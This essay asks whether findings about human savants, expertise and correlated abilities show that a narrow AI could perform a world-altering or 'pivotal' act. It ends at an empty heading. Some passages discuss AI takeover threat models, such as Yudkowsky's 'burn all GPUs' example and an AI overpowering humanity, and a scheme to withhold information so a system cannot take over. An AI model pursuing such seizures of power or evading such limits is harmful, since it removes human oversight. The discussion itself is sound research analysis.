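# Why evidence about human cognitive dissociations may not carry over to trained AI systems

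## The argument from savants and experts to narrow AI

People who study the risks of advanced AI have often asked whether an AI system could do one thing of world-changing importance, such as inventing a decisive technology, without having the broad abilities that would make it dangerous. If it could, humanity might benefit from very powerful AI, or be protected by it, without first learning to control a machine that outperforms people at everything. People arguing about this question often draw on the human mind because it is the most familiar example of high intelligence. Some people have one extraordinary ability while their other abilities are ordinary or impaired, and brain damage can remove one ability while sparing another. These cases are used as evidence that an AI could be powerful but narrow. However, people who are good at one sort of mental work are usually good at other sorts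 too, which is used as evidence against that possibility.

Psychologists say a person shows a *dissociation* when one ability is present or strong and another is absent or weak. The term applies equally well to machines. Calendrical savants are a human example. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes them as able to name the day of the week for any date over decades or sometimes centuries, despite a cognitive or developmental disability.

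### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and pivotal acts

Narrow AI is AI that is competent in one domain and incompetent in most others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in view of its camera. Narrowness comes in degrees. DeepMind's AlphaGo played only the board game Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by a single method. AlphaZero is therefore somewhat less narrow, but it still cannot drive a car.

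A general-purpose model is one that developers train on broad data and that performs many unrelated tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are examples. The *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples of such tasks. Companies also adapt these models to specific applications, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes, so a product can look narrow when its underlying model is not. General-purpose models are fairly recent. An older forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, describes great progress in narrow areas and very little in general intelligence. That was a fair summary when the best-known systems were chess engines and a quiz-show machine, but it is now badly out of date.

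General-purpose models can have very uneven abilities. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and have struggled with others, like counting, that most adults find trivial. The label makes it easy to confuse these chatbots with the machine that people hope for in this debate, which would be extremely good at one thing and capable of very little else. A chatbot that writes code and translates legal documents but miscounts the letters in a word has a broad range of abilities with a gap in it.

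The narrow AI's peak ability would have to be high enough for a *world-altering task*, one that would change the course of world events. A *pivotal act* is a world-altering task that would also prevent anyone from later building a catastrophic AI. Cheap fusion power would alter the world without being a pivotal act, since AI laboratories would carry on as before.

The best-known account of pivotal acts is point 6 of *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects that about two years after one developer has an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) that could destroy the world, five others will have one. He argues that a developer who builds something weak and safe changes nothing, because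 somebody else will build the strong version. So while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act, a single very large action that stops the rest.

Yudkowsky's example is "burn all GPUs", which means having nanomachines find and destroy the processors on which developers train and run large AI systems. He does not propose doing this, and thinks it would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He chose it partly because every real candidate he knows of is politically unmentionable, and an example he can disown keeps the discussion on the technical point. He uses it to indicate the level of power required, calling it a "mild overestimate" of what a developer would have to do, and of how much machine cognition it would take, to stop somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years.

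He then uses the example to test clever proposals for making AI safe, asking whether each would still work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. One can apply the same test to any candidate for narrow AI. Deep Blue is very narrow, but it comes nowhere near that level of capability. Yudkowsky himself denies that any pivotal act is weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

### Two arguments from human beings

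The case for narrow world-altering AI seldom appears in full. Written out as premises, the version that starts from people goes as follows.

1. Savants and specialists show extreme skill in one domain without matching general ability.
2. So a mind can have extreme skill in one domain and little ability elsewhere.
3. So a narrow AI that performs a world-altering task is feasible.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from savant skills and from research on expertise. Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* describes savant skills as narrow, highly structured and rule-based. The philosopher Kilov (2026) argues that human expertise is largely specific to its domain, and so pictures AGI as an archipelago of experts. He is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that true intelligence does more with less by compressing and generalising, unlike a vast assemblage of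 specialised calculators. Kilov is not writing about pivotal acts, but his argument, like the three premises above, moves from how skill is organised in people to how it might be organised in a machine.

Everyday machines already show that superhuman skill doesn't require breadth. The physicist Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the pocket calculator he had at the age of ten was much better at multiplying than he will ever be. But a calculator carries out a procedure that its designers fully understood beforehand. Nobody has such a procedure for producing a world-altering invention, so a system would have to learn or discover one. A savant's brain is a learning system of broadly the same sort as a physicist's, and its abilities have ended up lopsided. Savants therefore look like better evidence than calculators that a system that has to learn its skills could also be narrow.

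Even so, the step from premise 2 to the conclusion has a gap unrelated to the difference between brains and machines. The conclusion follows only if some world-altering task fits inside one domain, as calendar calculation does. Inventing nanotechnology might fit inside one domain, or it might require knowledge from many fields of science.

The opposing argument also starts from people.

1. Human mental abilities hang together: people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.
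2. One evolved brain opened all the sciences at once, although evolution never selected it for science.
3. So high-level scientific ability comes as a package rather than subject by subject.
4. So an AI able to perform a world-altering task would very probably be broadly capable, and a narrow one is unlikely.

Premise 1 is the observation behind what psychologists call the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in test scores. Premise 2 comes from Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023). The two are independent. Even if human test scores were entirely uncorrelated, it would still be striking that a brain shaped by other problems can do astrophysics and category theory.

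In both lists, every step before the conclusion is about people, or about minds with people as the only examples given, while the conclusion is about machines. Both arguments therefore need the missing premise that what holds for people also holds for trained systems, meaning systems that acquire their abilities by training on data.

An exchange in the comments on *The Bullseye Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post against AI doom, makes this premise explicit. One commenter thinks that an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant area to conquer the world, and that an AI is very unlikely to achieve this because a human is very unlikely to. Another replies, "I'm not sure that follows?", and expects improvements on such tasks to be highly correlated in general-purpose AIs. Neither disputes the claim about humans, but they disagree about whether it is evidence about AI.

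The argument from savants relies on a weaker missing premise than the argument from correlated abilities. It requires only that if a brain can be lopsided in this way, some trained system can be too. The argument from correlated abilities requires that whatever makes abilities rise and fall together in people also does so in trained systems. That is a claim about a tendency, which is harder to carry over than a possibility because it depends on how the whole population came about.

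The existence claim does not automatically carry over to AI either. In the forum thread *Are superhuman savants real?*, the person asking reasons that if genetic quirks or injuries can produce abilities out of ordinary people's reach, then our intuitions about what is "close" in brain design space are poor. Even if that is right, it only tells us which minds are a small step from a normal human brain. A neural network that starts from random numbers and learns from a data set does not start anywhere near a human brain, so the designs close to it may be quite different. Savant-like designs could be further from it than they are from a human brain or, just as possibly, much nearer.

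Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the missing premise almost entirely. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with patterns of strength and weakness unlike human ones, because its architecture, environment and goals all differ from ours. In their view, a high IQ test score, whatever it may indicate about a person, does not justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities. This weakens the argument for correlated abilities, but it does not support narrow AI, because if human patterns are a poor guide to machines, savants are a poor guide too. An advocate of narrow AI who cites savants but dismisses the general factor needs to explain why one finding carries over and the other does not.

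### What "feasible" can mean

The savant cases and the correlations are compatible as findings about people, because abilities can go together in nearly everyone even if a few people have some without the others. The two conclusions conflict only once "feasible" is defined, and the word is used for at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that narrow world-altering AI is possible in principle, meaning that some possible program would do the task and little else. Hardly anyone in this debate denies it. Bensinger considers two hard jobs, open-heart surgery under messy ordinary conditions and the full range of work that scientists do in one hard science. He suspects that one could in principle build a narrow system that is good at those jobs but lacks the mental machinery for reasoning about all the hard sciences. Yudkowsky likewise says he is not claiming that anything is impossible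 in principle, and imagines that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. So if the evidence from savants shows only that lopsided minds are possible, it supports a point that the pessimists already accept.

A stronger claim is that engineers could build such a system with foreseeable methods, which for now means training neural networks and choosing what they learn from. A commenter in a thread that the Effective Altruism Forum lists as *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* proposes a way to do this. Developers would withhold enough detail about the physical world and human biology that the system could not model the world well enough to take over. They would give it only the information it needs to produce useful answers, and act only on solutions they can verify or test. The commenter thinks such a system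 might still "flip the board". Evidence from savants tells us little about whether this would work, because that depends on what networks learn from restricted data and whether the remaining information is enough for the task.

The strongest claim is that people could build the narrow system before a general one exists. Whatever is possible in principle, Bensinger very strongly expects that in practice people will find general reasoners that can do the hard jobs before they work out how to make narrow ones. By a general reasoner he means a system with the basic machinery for all the hard sciences. That is a much higher bar than performing many unrelated tasks, so the existence of general-purpose models does not by itself show whether he is right. He also points out that a system that can't do physics may still be a general reasoner in his sense, because it may simply never have acquired the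 knowledge, as is true of many clever people.

For a pivotal act, it matters a great deal whether the narrow system or the general one comes first. Engineers might one day extract a narrow system from a general one, and that would count as building it with foreseeable methods, but by then somebody would have made the general system that the plan was supposed to avoid. The order is partly a political choice. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to block AGI and superintelligence and let industry build controllable "Tool AI" instead, which he thinks would deliver almost everything people want from AI. Under that policy, developers would have as long as they needed to build narrow systems. Those systems would also no longer have to perform a pivotal act, since the law would already prevent what the act was meant to prevent.

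### Narrow does not mean safe

An AI kept narrow for safety would avoid only the dangers that depend on breadth. If an AI must be near the best at everything to overpower humanity, a narrow one could not do it. But a tool confined to biology can still be dangerous in biology, and a person with bad intentions can supply whatever breadth the tool lacks. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the scientific report of that name, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, though "potential" is a loose measure and does not mean that anyone has misused them.

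Aguirre favours narrow tools, but he writes that calling an AI system a tool does not make it inherently safe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He also counts a small language model among the least problematic systems. Such a model is general but poses very little danger because it is weak.

Tegmark distinguishes three AI "superpowers": domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports him as saying that systems with only one or two of them, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold or a self-driving car, are controllable tools that pose no existential threat. These examples are reassuring partly because of the tasks the systems perform. A machine that designed and ran nanomachines and acted on its own, but knew nothing else, would also have only two of the three powers. Yudkowsky would not call that machine safe. He considers his GPU-burner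 dangerous because building nanotechnology already means operating in a dangerous domain at a dangerous level of capability.

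## When a finding about people carries over to machines

The argument from savants and the argument from correlated abilities both depend on findings about people carrying over to trained systems. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that one sophisticated performance is good evidence of broad competence in a person but not in a machine. The inference works for people because of some trait that a machine may lack.

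One has to know what makes a finding about people true of them to decide whether it supports a claim about AI. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in cases involving planets, laboratory animals and black holes.

### What makes an analogy a good one

An argument from analogy starts from a *source*, which we know about, and draws a conclusion about a *target*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think those planets have inhabitants too.

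The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy as a table with one column for each system. Each row shows whether the two systems are alike in some respect, and each column shows how the features of one system are related, such as whether having a moon helps support life. The *positive analogy* is the known similarities, the *negative analogy* is the known differences, and the *neutral analogy* is the features of the source that the target may or may not have.

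When we reason from savants to neural networks, the positive analogy (the known similarities) includes the fact that both learn their skills. The negative analogy (the known differences) includes the savant's body and childhood, and the network's random starting weights. The neutral analogy (what we don't yet know to be similar or different) includes whatever lets a savant's one skill get so far ahead of the rest, since nobody knows whether a network capable of hard scientific work would have a counterpart.

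Counting similarities and differences is an unreliable way to judge whether a finding about people carries over to machines. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one, but there is no agreed way to count a thing's properties, and many similarities are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do the same. Long lists of ways in which brains do or don't resemble neural networks have the same weakness.

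Hesse therefore required a causal connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the inferred feature. This is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. The philosopher Paul Bartha requires only a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, which could be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

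The argument "Savants exist, so narrow AI is feasible" does not yet meet Bartha's first condition, because it does not include an explanation of why a savant's abilities are so uneven. Until its advocate gives one, a critic cannot check whether networks lack whatever causes the unevenness.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* is about inferences from one population to another, such as from cancer in rats to cancer in people. The simplest policy is to assume that a causal relationship found in one population holds in another unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, points out that this policy makes extrapolation easier to justify for people who know little about either population, because they have few reasons for doubt. Under this policy, someone who knew nothing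 about neural networks could assume that they are like savants.

The alternative is to check that the same mechanism operates in both populations, but this leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple version. Suppose that X causes Z and Z causes Y in population A, and we want to know whether X causes Y in population B. We could check whether X causes Z and Z causes Y in B, but once we have established both, we know the answer for B and no longer need A.

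Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the whole causal chain in the source, then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Late stages are the most informative, because any earlier difference would have to show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and people exposed to them have more liver cancer. Many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer by itself, and deliberately exposing people to aflatoxins to settle the question would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species process the poisons. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poisons very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed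 the same kind of DNA mutation as exposed rats. Rats were therefore the better model for people, even though they are much more like mice than like people in most other ways.

Khosrowi doubts that this method helps much with forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in people, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancers. A forecast concerns a cause that nobody has yet introduced into the target population, so there may be no late stages to inspect. Narrow world-altering AI is such a case, because nobody has built it.

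Khosrowi also notes that the same cause can work differently in two populations. Extra tutoring might raise marks in one school and lower them in another, where classmates look down on the pupils who need it. Showing that brains and networks share a feature is therefore not enough, because that feature might make abilities more separate in one and less separate in the other.

AI researchers have a large advantage over toxicologists because they can examine the inside of existing networks, damage them and retrain them on different data, without the ethical limits on experiments with people. When such an experiment answers the question directly, the human evidence becomes mostly redundant, as the extrapolator's circle implies. Human evidence is most useful for abilities that no available network has yet reached, but for those abilities it is also hardest to check that the same cause operates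 in both people and machines.

### Four kinds of cause

This work leads to a two-step rule. The first step is to identify what causes the finding in people, and the second is to check whether that cause operates in the machine with the same effect. For findings about mental abilities, it helps to distinguish four kinds of cause.

A finding about people may result from the structure of the task rather than from human biology. Working out the weekday for a given date, for example, takes some arithmetic and a few facts about the calendar, whether a person or a machine does it. A finding that depends only on the task's structure should carry over to any system that performs the same task, but it is weak evidence about other tasks, such as inventing a decisive technology.

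Human experts may also be specialised because they learn from experience. Anything that learns this way has limited experience and tends to become good at what it has practised. If this explains human specialisation, it may well apply to neural networks too, though not to a pocket calculator, which does not learn. But "learning" covers very different processes, and a network that takes in more text than a person could read in many lifetimes does not face the same limits as a student choosing between law and medicine.

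Other findings may result from how the human brain is built and how it develops. One gene can affect many parts of the brain, and one artery supplies several neighbouring regions. When a stroke blocks that artery, abilities may fail together only because the regions they depend on share a blood supply. Artificial networks have no arteries, so such a finding carries over only if something in the network has the same effect.

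Finally, a finding about people may reflect human life history or the way researchers found their cases. Nearly every human specialist learned to walk, talk and get along with other people long before specialising, but developers can give a network a very different history. Sampling is a more basic problem, because researchers are more likely to write up striking cases than dull ones, and a pattern that comes from this selection may not even be true of people in general.

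A single finding can have several causes. Human abilities tend to be correlated, for example, and this might be because of genes, schooling, or tests that draw on the same skills. Each explanation implies a different prediction for machines.

### How much a doubtful link is worth

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker evidence about people can become when its cause may not operate in machines. Let H be the claim that narrow world-altering AI is feasible, and let E be a finding about people that seems to favour H, such as the existence of savants. Let s be the probability that whatever causes E in people also operates in machines, and assume that s is the same whether or not H is true.

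If the cause is shared, suppose that the chance of seeing E is 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the cause is not shared, E has nothing to do with H, and its chance is 0.5 either way. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

P(E given H) = 0.8s + 0.5(1 − s)

P(E given not H) = 0.2s + 0.5(1 − s)

Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which E multiplies the odds of H. The results below are for someone who starts at 50%.

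| s | P(E given H) | P(E given not H) | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.86 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |

With a one-in-five chance that the cause is shared (s = 0.2), evidence that would have shifted a reader's estimate by thirty points shifts it by six. The shift is even smaller if E was likely without a shared cause, and it may have been, because a few very lopsided minds may be almost inevitable among billions of people. If the chance of E without a shared cause is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the final estimate is only about 54%.

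The same calculation applies to the correlation between human abilities, with 0.8 and 0.2 swapped because that finding counts against H. If we treat the two findings as independent evidence and both have s = 0.2, they cancel exactly. If the correlation has s = 0.6 and the savant finding stays at 0.2, the reader's probability for H is about 37%. The answer depends heavily on which causes are shared.

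Physics has a more developed version of this reasoning. Physicists expect black holes to give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed it, so some look for a similar effect in fluids from which sound cannot escape. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) prove that a result in the fluid can raise the probability of the claim about black holes if both depend on a shared assumption that is neither certain nor ruled out. If their assumptions are independent, the result doesn't change that probability, even when the equations for both systems have the same form. They also find that confirmation levels off as experimenters add new kinds of fluid, because the experiments can only support the shared assumption. Similarly, another hundred case reports would make us more certain that savants exist, but would not make it more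 likely that networks share the cause.

Some people dispute that such experiments confirm anything about black holes. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) calls the reasoning circular because it presupposes that the physicists' model describes black holes, which is part of what they want to find out. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) grants that the inference relies on a principle of uniformity whose reliability is in doubt, but replies that several lines of evidence together can reduce that doubt. The objection is less serious for AI than for black holes because researchers can experiment on networks to investigate whether a cause is shared, at least in the systems that exist now, instead of presupposing it.

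### Different from people, but still competent

When s is zero, the reader stays at 50%. Finding that machines lack the human cause of an ability removes one piece of evidence that they have the ability, but they may have acquired it in some other way.

Psychologists already guard against a related mistake with infants and animals. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system does (performance) from what it knows or can do (competence). Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands. Sometimes a fairer test still finds a difference in competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, in case only the shape of his throat kept him from speaking, and he still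 did not master its grammar. Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be equally fair, for example by placing similar limits on both.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of judging language models unfairly, one of which is to take every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability. In an experiment on sentences with nested clauses, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Processes inside a network can also hide an ability. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers they memorised earlier interfere.

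Anyone who wants a narrow system for safety cannot conclude from poor scores on biology questions that a model lacks competence in biology, since a better prompt or more time to compute may bring it out.

The other kind of unfairness, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing an ability because it works differently from the human one. A network with a general method for adding can add, even if no person has ever used that method, but one that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

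Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a definition. One could object that human thought must be the right standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human writing. But if we define scientific ability as whatever human general reasoning does, a narrow AI scientist is impossible by definition, and no experiment on a machine could show otherwise.

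## What savants and experts show

How much savants can tell us about narrow AI depends on how uneven their abilities are and why. Broadly, a savant is a person with a developmental condition or a brain injury who has one skill far above their general level, and often far above most people's. Psychologists use different thresholds for who counts as a savant, so their estimates of how common savants are differ more than sixfold.

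### Counting savants

About half of all savants are autistic, and most estimates of how common savant skills are cover autistic people. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant*, put the share of autistic people with savant skills at 10–30%. In the database they used, 712 of 2,744 autistic children (26%) had at least one reported savant skill. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, list a wider range of estimates and add their own, shown in the last row below.

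| Autistic people counted | What counted as a special skill | Share with one |
|---|---|---|
| Children whose parents answered a postal survey | Any "special abilities" | 9.8% |
| 254 people, average IQ 73 | A current skill above the person's general level and above their age group | 13% |
| 137 people aged 11–55 | A skill of that sort, or an exceptional score on part of an IQ test | 28.5% |
| 125 people aged 3–20 | A skill that is outstanding given how the person functions otherwise | 42% |
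| 254 people, average IQ 87 | A skill above the person's general level and above their age group, now or in the past | 62.6% |

The 13% and the 62.6% come from the same standard interview with parents. Meilleur and colleagues think their figure is higher mainly because they also counted past skills. A child who reads fluently at three stands out, but other children may have caught up by ten, and an interviewer who asks only about current skills will then miss it. Their sample also had a higher average IQ, and special skills are more common among autistic people with higher IQs.

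Nearly all these figures rely on parents' reports, and a child can qualify by being clearly better at puzzles than others of the same age. People with spectacular skills are much rarer. Most of the people counted also have more than one skill. In Meilleur and colleagues' sample, 72% of those with one special skill had at least one more.

The 28.5% comes from a 2009 study by Howlin and colleagues. They asked parents about savant skills and looked for any part of the Wechsler IQ test on which a person scored at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above their own. Parents reported a savant skill in sixteen people, most often calculation. Another fifteen had an exceptional test score, most often for copying patterns with blocks, and eight had both.

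In that study, nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 met the criteria for a savant skill, though a sample of 137 cannot rule out rare exceptions. (Non-verbal tests use puzzles that need little language, and 100 is average.) Meilleur and colleagues found that general ability matters above that level too, since autistic people with special skills had an average IQ of about 90, against about 80 for those without. These findings don't fit the popular picture of a savant as someone with a brilliant skill and no general ability. If general ability were irrelevant to savant skills, they should be just as common among people who have very little of it. An IQ of 50 is still very low, so a savant's skill can far exceed their other abilities.

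### Calendar calculators

The calendar has regularities that let a person name the weekday for any date with far less memory than a full table of dates would need. For example, April and July always begin on the same weekday. The whole pattern repeats every 28 years unless a century year without a leap day falls in between, and it always repeats every 400 years.

The psychologists Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor argued, partly from response times, that savants use these regularities. In their tests, calendar savants answered faster when the previous question was about a date in a matching month. Somebody who looked up each date separately in a memorised table would not answer a question about July any faster after one about April.

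*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* reports that calendar savants work out the calendar's laws after seeing only a few calendars, without using an explicit procedure. They can also answer in reverse, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can give the weekday of 31 July 1914. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes an autistic man, FC, who was tested on only twenty dates. He got nine out of ten right for years he had lived through and nine out of ten for future years, where guessing would get one in seven. His parents had not known that he could do it. He said he thinks of the weekdays as musical notes, with C for Monday and B for Sunday.

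Memory still plays a part, and it may be the main explanation for some famous feats. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* discusses Daniel Tammet, who has divided 13 by 97 in his head to a great many decimal places. The digits repeat every 96 places, so a performer can memorize them in chunks. Ronald Doerfler, who performs such feats himself, timed Tammet's recitation and found that Tammet slowed down between chunks. The article also criticizes many scientific publications for calling somebody a savant without substantial proof.

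People without any disability can learn calendar calculation too. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* gives the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway as examples, and suggests that the skill is rare among ordinary people mainly because few of them care about it. So the skill does not require a mind with very uneven abilities. Calendar savants are unusual because they learned it despite finding much of daily life difficult.

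### Christopher and the invented language

Researchers have mostly tested savants on skills they already have. Christopher, an Englishman born in 1962, is especially informative because linguists also taught him new languages and recorded what he failed to learn.

Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, in *The Signs of a Savant*, describe a man who can read, write, speak and translate more than twenty languages, with varying fluency, but cannot play noughts and crosses. His verbal IQ scores are close to average, between 89 and 102. On a vocabulary test he scored 121 in English, 114 in German and 110 in French. His non-verbal scores range from about 40 to 76, so whether he falls below Howlin's floor of 50 depends on the test.

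Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993), in *Learning the impossible*, taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, which they had made up. They follow the linguist Noam Chomsky in thinking that people have an inborn language faculty that can only handle certain kinds of grammar. Epun's grammar was ordinary at first, but later lessons added rules that, as far as they knew, no human language has. They reasoned that if Christopher had a good language faculty and weak general reasoning, he should fail to learn these rules, while ordinary students could solve them as puzzles. Four linguistics undergraduates took the same lessons, with these results:

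- To make a sentence negative in Epun, one puts the verb before the subject and adds no word for "not". Christopher got more than half of the negatives wrong at first and about half right later on. The students made no mistakes.
- In the past tense, the object goes to the front of the sentence. The lesson stated this outright, but Christopher got every past-tense sentence with an object wrong when translating into Epun. Only one student had much trouble.
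- To add emphasis, one attaches an ending to the third word, whatever that word happens to be. Christopher never worked this out, and neither did any of the students.
- After "she and I", the verb takes the ending for a group of women that does not include the speaker. Christopher learned this, while three of the four students used the normal ending for "we".

The past tense results were much as the researchers had predicted, but the emphasis rule results were not, because the students' ample general intelligence didn't help them. Smith and Tsimpli acknowledge in their short account that even the students couldn't cope with a rule that involved counting words. Students who knew less linguistics might have done better, since these four kept trying sensible linguistic hypotheses. Four people are also too few for a statistical comparison with Christopher.

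His gift also covers only some parts of language. Morgan, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Classifier learning and modality in a polyglot savant*, say that he learns vocabulary and word endings remarkably fast, but that after a while he stops improving at sentence structure and falls back on English. They gave him an eight-month course in British Sign Language and compared him with forty university students who were also beginners. He learned the signs and understood negation about as well as the students did.

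He failed at *classifiers*, handshapes that a signer places in the space in front of the body to show where things are. When he matched signed sentences containing classifiers to English translations, he got 20% right and the students averaged 89%. With pictures instead of translations, he got 10% and they got 72%. Both of his scores are worse than guessing. When he was shown the signs for a book on a bed, he chose a picture of a book under a bed. He had recognised the objects but got their positions wrong. Thinking about space is also one of his weakest abilities outside language, so even his best skill failed where it needed an ability he lacked.

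Smith and Tsimpli see Christopher as evidence that language is separate from general intelligence. Bates (1997) disagrees in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, her review of their book about him. Healthy children learn most of their grammar between about eighteen months and three years, so learning grammar cannot require more general ability than a toddler has. Christopher has a mental age of at least five even on his worst tests. To show that language doesn't depend on general ability, one would need someone who learned grammar without the abilities of a two-year-old, and no savant on record comes close to that.

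Bates also doubts that Christopher's skill is beyond ordinary people. He spends most of his waking hours on languages, and an ordinary person who did the same might learn words just as fast. On one translation test, he ranked about fourth when compared with fourteen college students. Bates seems right that his case doesn't show that language can develop without general ability, though it does show, as she accepts, that one person's verbal and spatial abilities can be very far apart.

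### Where savant skills turn up

Savant skills cluster in a few domains. In Meilleur and colleagues' sample, parents reported outstanding memory for 53% of the autistic people and visual or spatial skills, such as doing puzzles, for 32%. Reading came next at 22%, followed by drawing, music and calculation at about 17% each. The savants in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reported their own skills. Memory was again the most common, with 26 reports, while art and mathematics had 16 each. Only three people reported calendar calculation, although it is the textbook example of a savant skill. Twelve reported fluency in different languages, which is surprising because Smith and colleagues call language a markedly unusual and perhaps unique domain for a savant. However, nobody had tested those twelve people the way linguists tested Christopher.

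None of these lists includes experimental science, medicine, law or running an organisation. This is partly because the standard interview covers only six kinds of skill, so it could not identify a savant surgeon. But other studies have allowed for skills of any kind, and the best-known cases still come from the familiar domains. Most of those domains have fixed rules or a stable pattern to reproduce, whereas inventing a decisive technology has neither.

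### Why the skills develop

One explanation is that autistic people perceive details unusually well. Meilleur and colleagues tested this by asking people to solve a difficult block puzzle and tell musical pitches apart. On at least one of these tasks, 57.5% of the autistic people did at least one standard deviation better than their IQ would suggest, compared with 13.2% of the non-autistic people.

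But autistic people with a musical talent were not significantly more likely to excel at pitch than others of similar intelligence, nor were those with visual talents significantly more likely to excel at the block puzzle. The sample was small and the result for music was close to significance, so a larger study might find a link. On this evidence, sharp perception may help explain why special skills are common in autism, but not why one person becomes skilled at music and another at calculation.

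Some of the unevenness also comes from the choice of IQ test. The Wechsler test relies heavily on language, which many autistic people find hard. When Meilleur and colleagues measured general ability with a non-verbal reasoning test instead, the autistic group's performance on the perceptual tasks no longer stood out from the group's general ability. Some people who look like savants with low general ability may therefore have good general ability that the usual test misses.

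Practice may also explain special skills in autistic people. In Meilleur and colleagues' sample, parents reported such skills for 28% of autistic participants aged two to five and 78% of those aged fourteen and over. This increase would be expected if skills take years to build. However, the count included past skills, so it cannot fall as a person gets older, which makes the increase weaker evidence for practice.

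Researchers disagree about what drives the practice. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum* (2017) found that savant children had much better working memory than similar children without such skills, and proposed that obsessive interest is part of the explanation. A survey of parents of 125 autistic children and young adults also linked special skills to good working memory and highly focused attention, but not to greater obsessiveness.

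A third view is that savants have a mental faculty that stayed intact while others were impaired. Smith and Tsimpli explain Christopher this way. They may well be right about him, but an intact faculty would only explain why his language is normal, not how he learned twenty languages, which also took decades of study.

Of these explanations, practice is the likeliest to carry over to a trained network, because it depends least on how human brains are built.

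Acquired savants are people whose skill appeared after an injury or illness. Some people with frontotemporal dementia, for instance, have started to paint well as their language declined. The damage may have released an ability they already had, but there is seldom a good record of what they could do beforehand. The skill may also come from practice, since a brain injury can give somebody a new obsession and a great deal of free time. Published cases are a biased sample because doctors rarely report patients who develop no new skill. Researchers have not yet established how often a skill appears without practice.

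### What experts add

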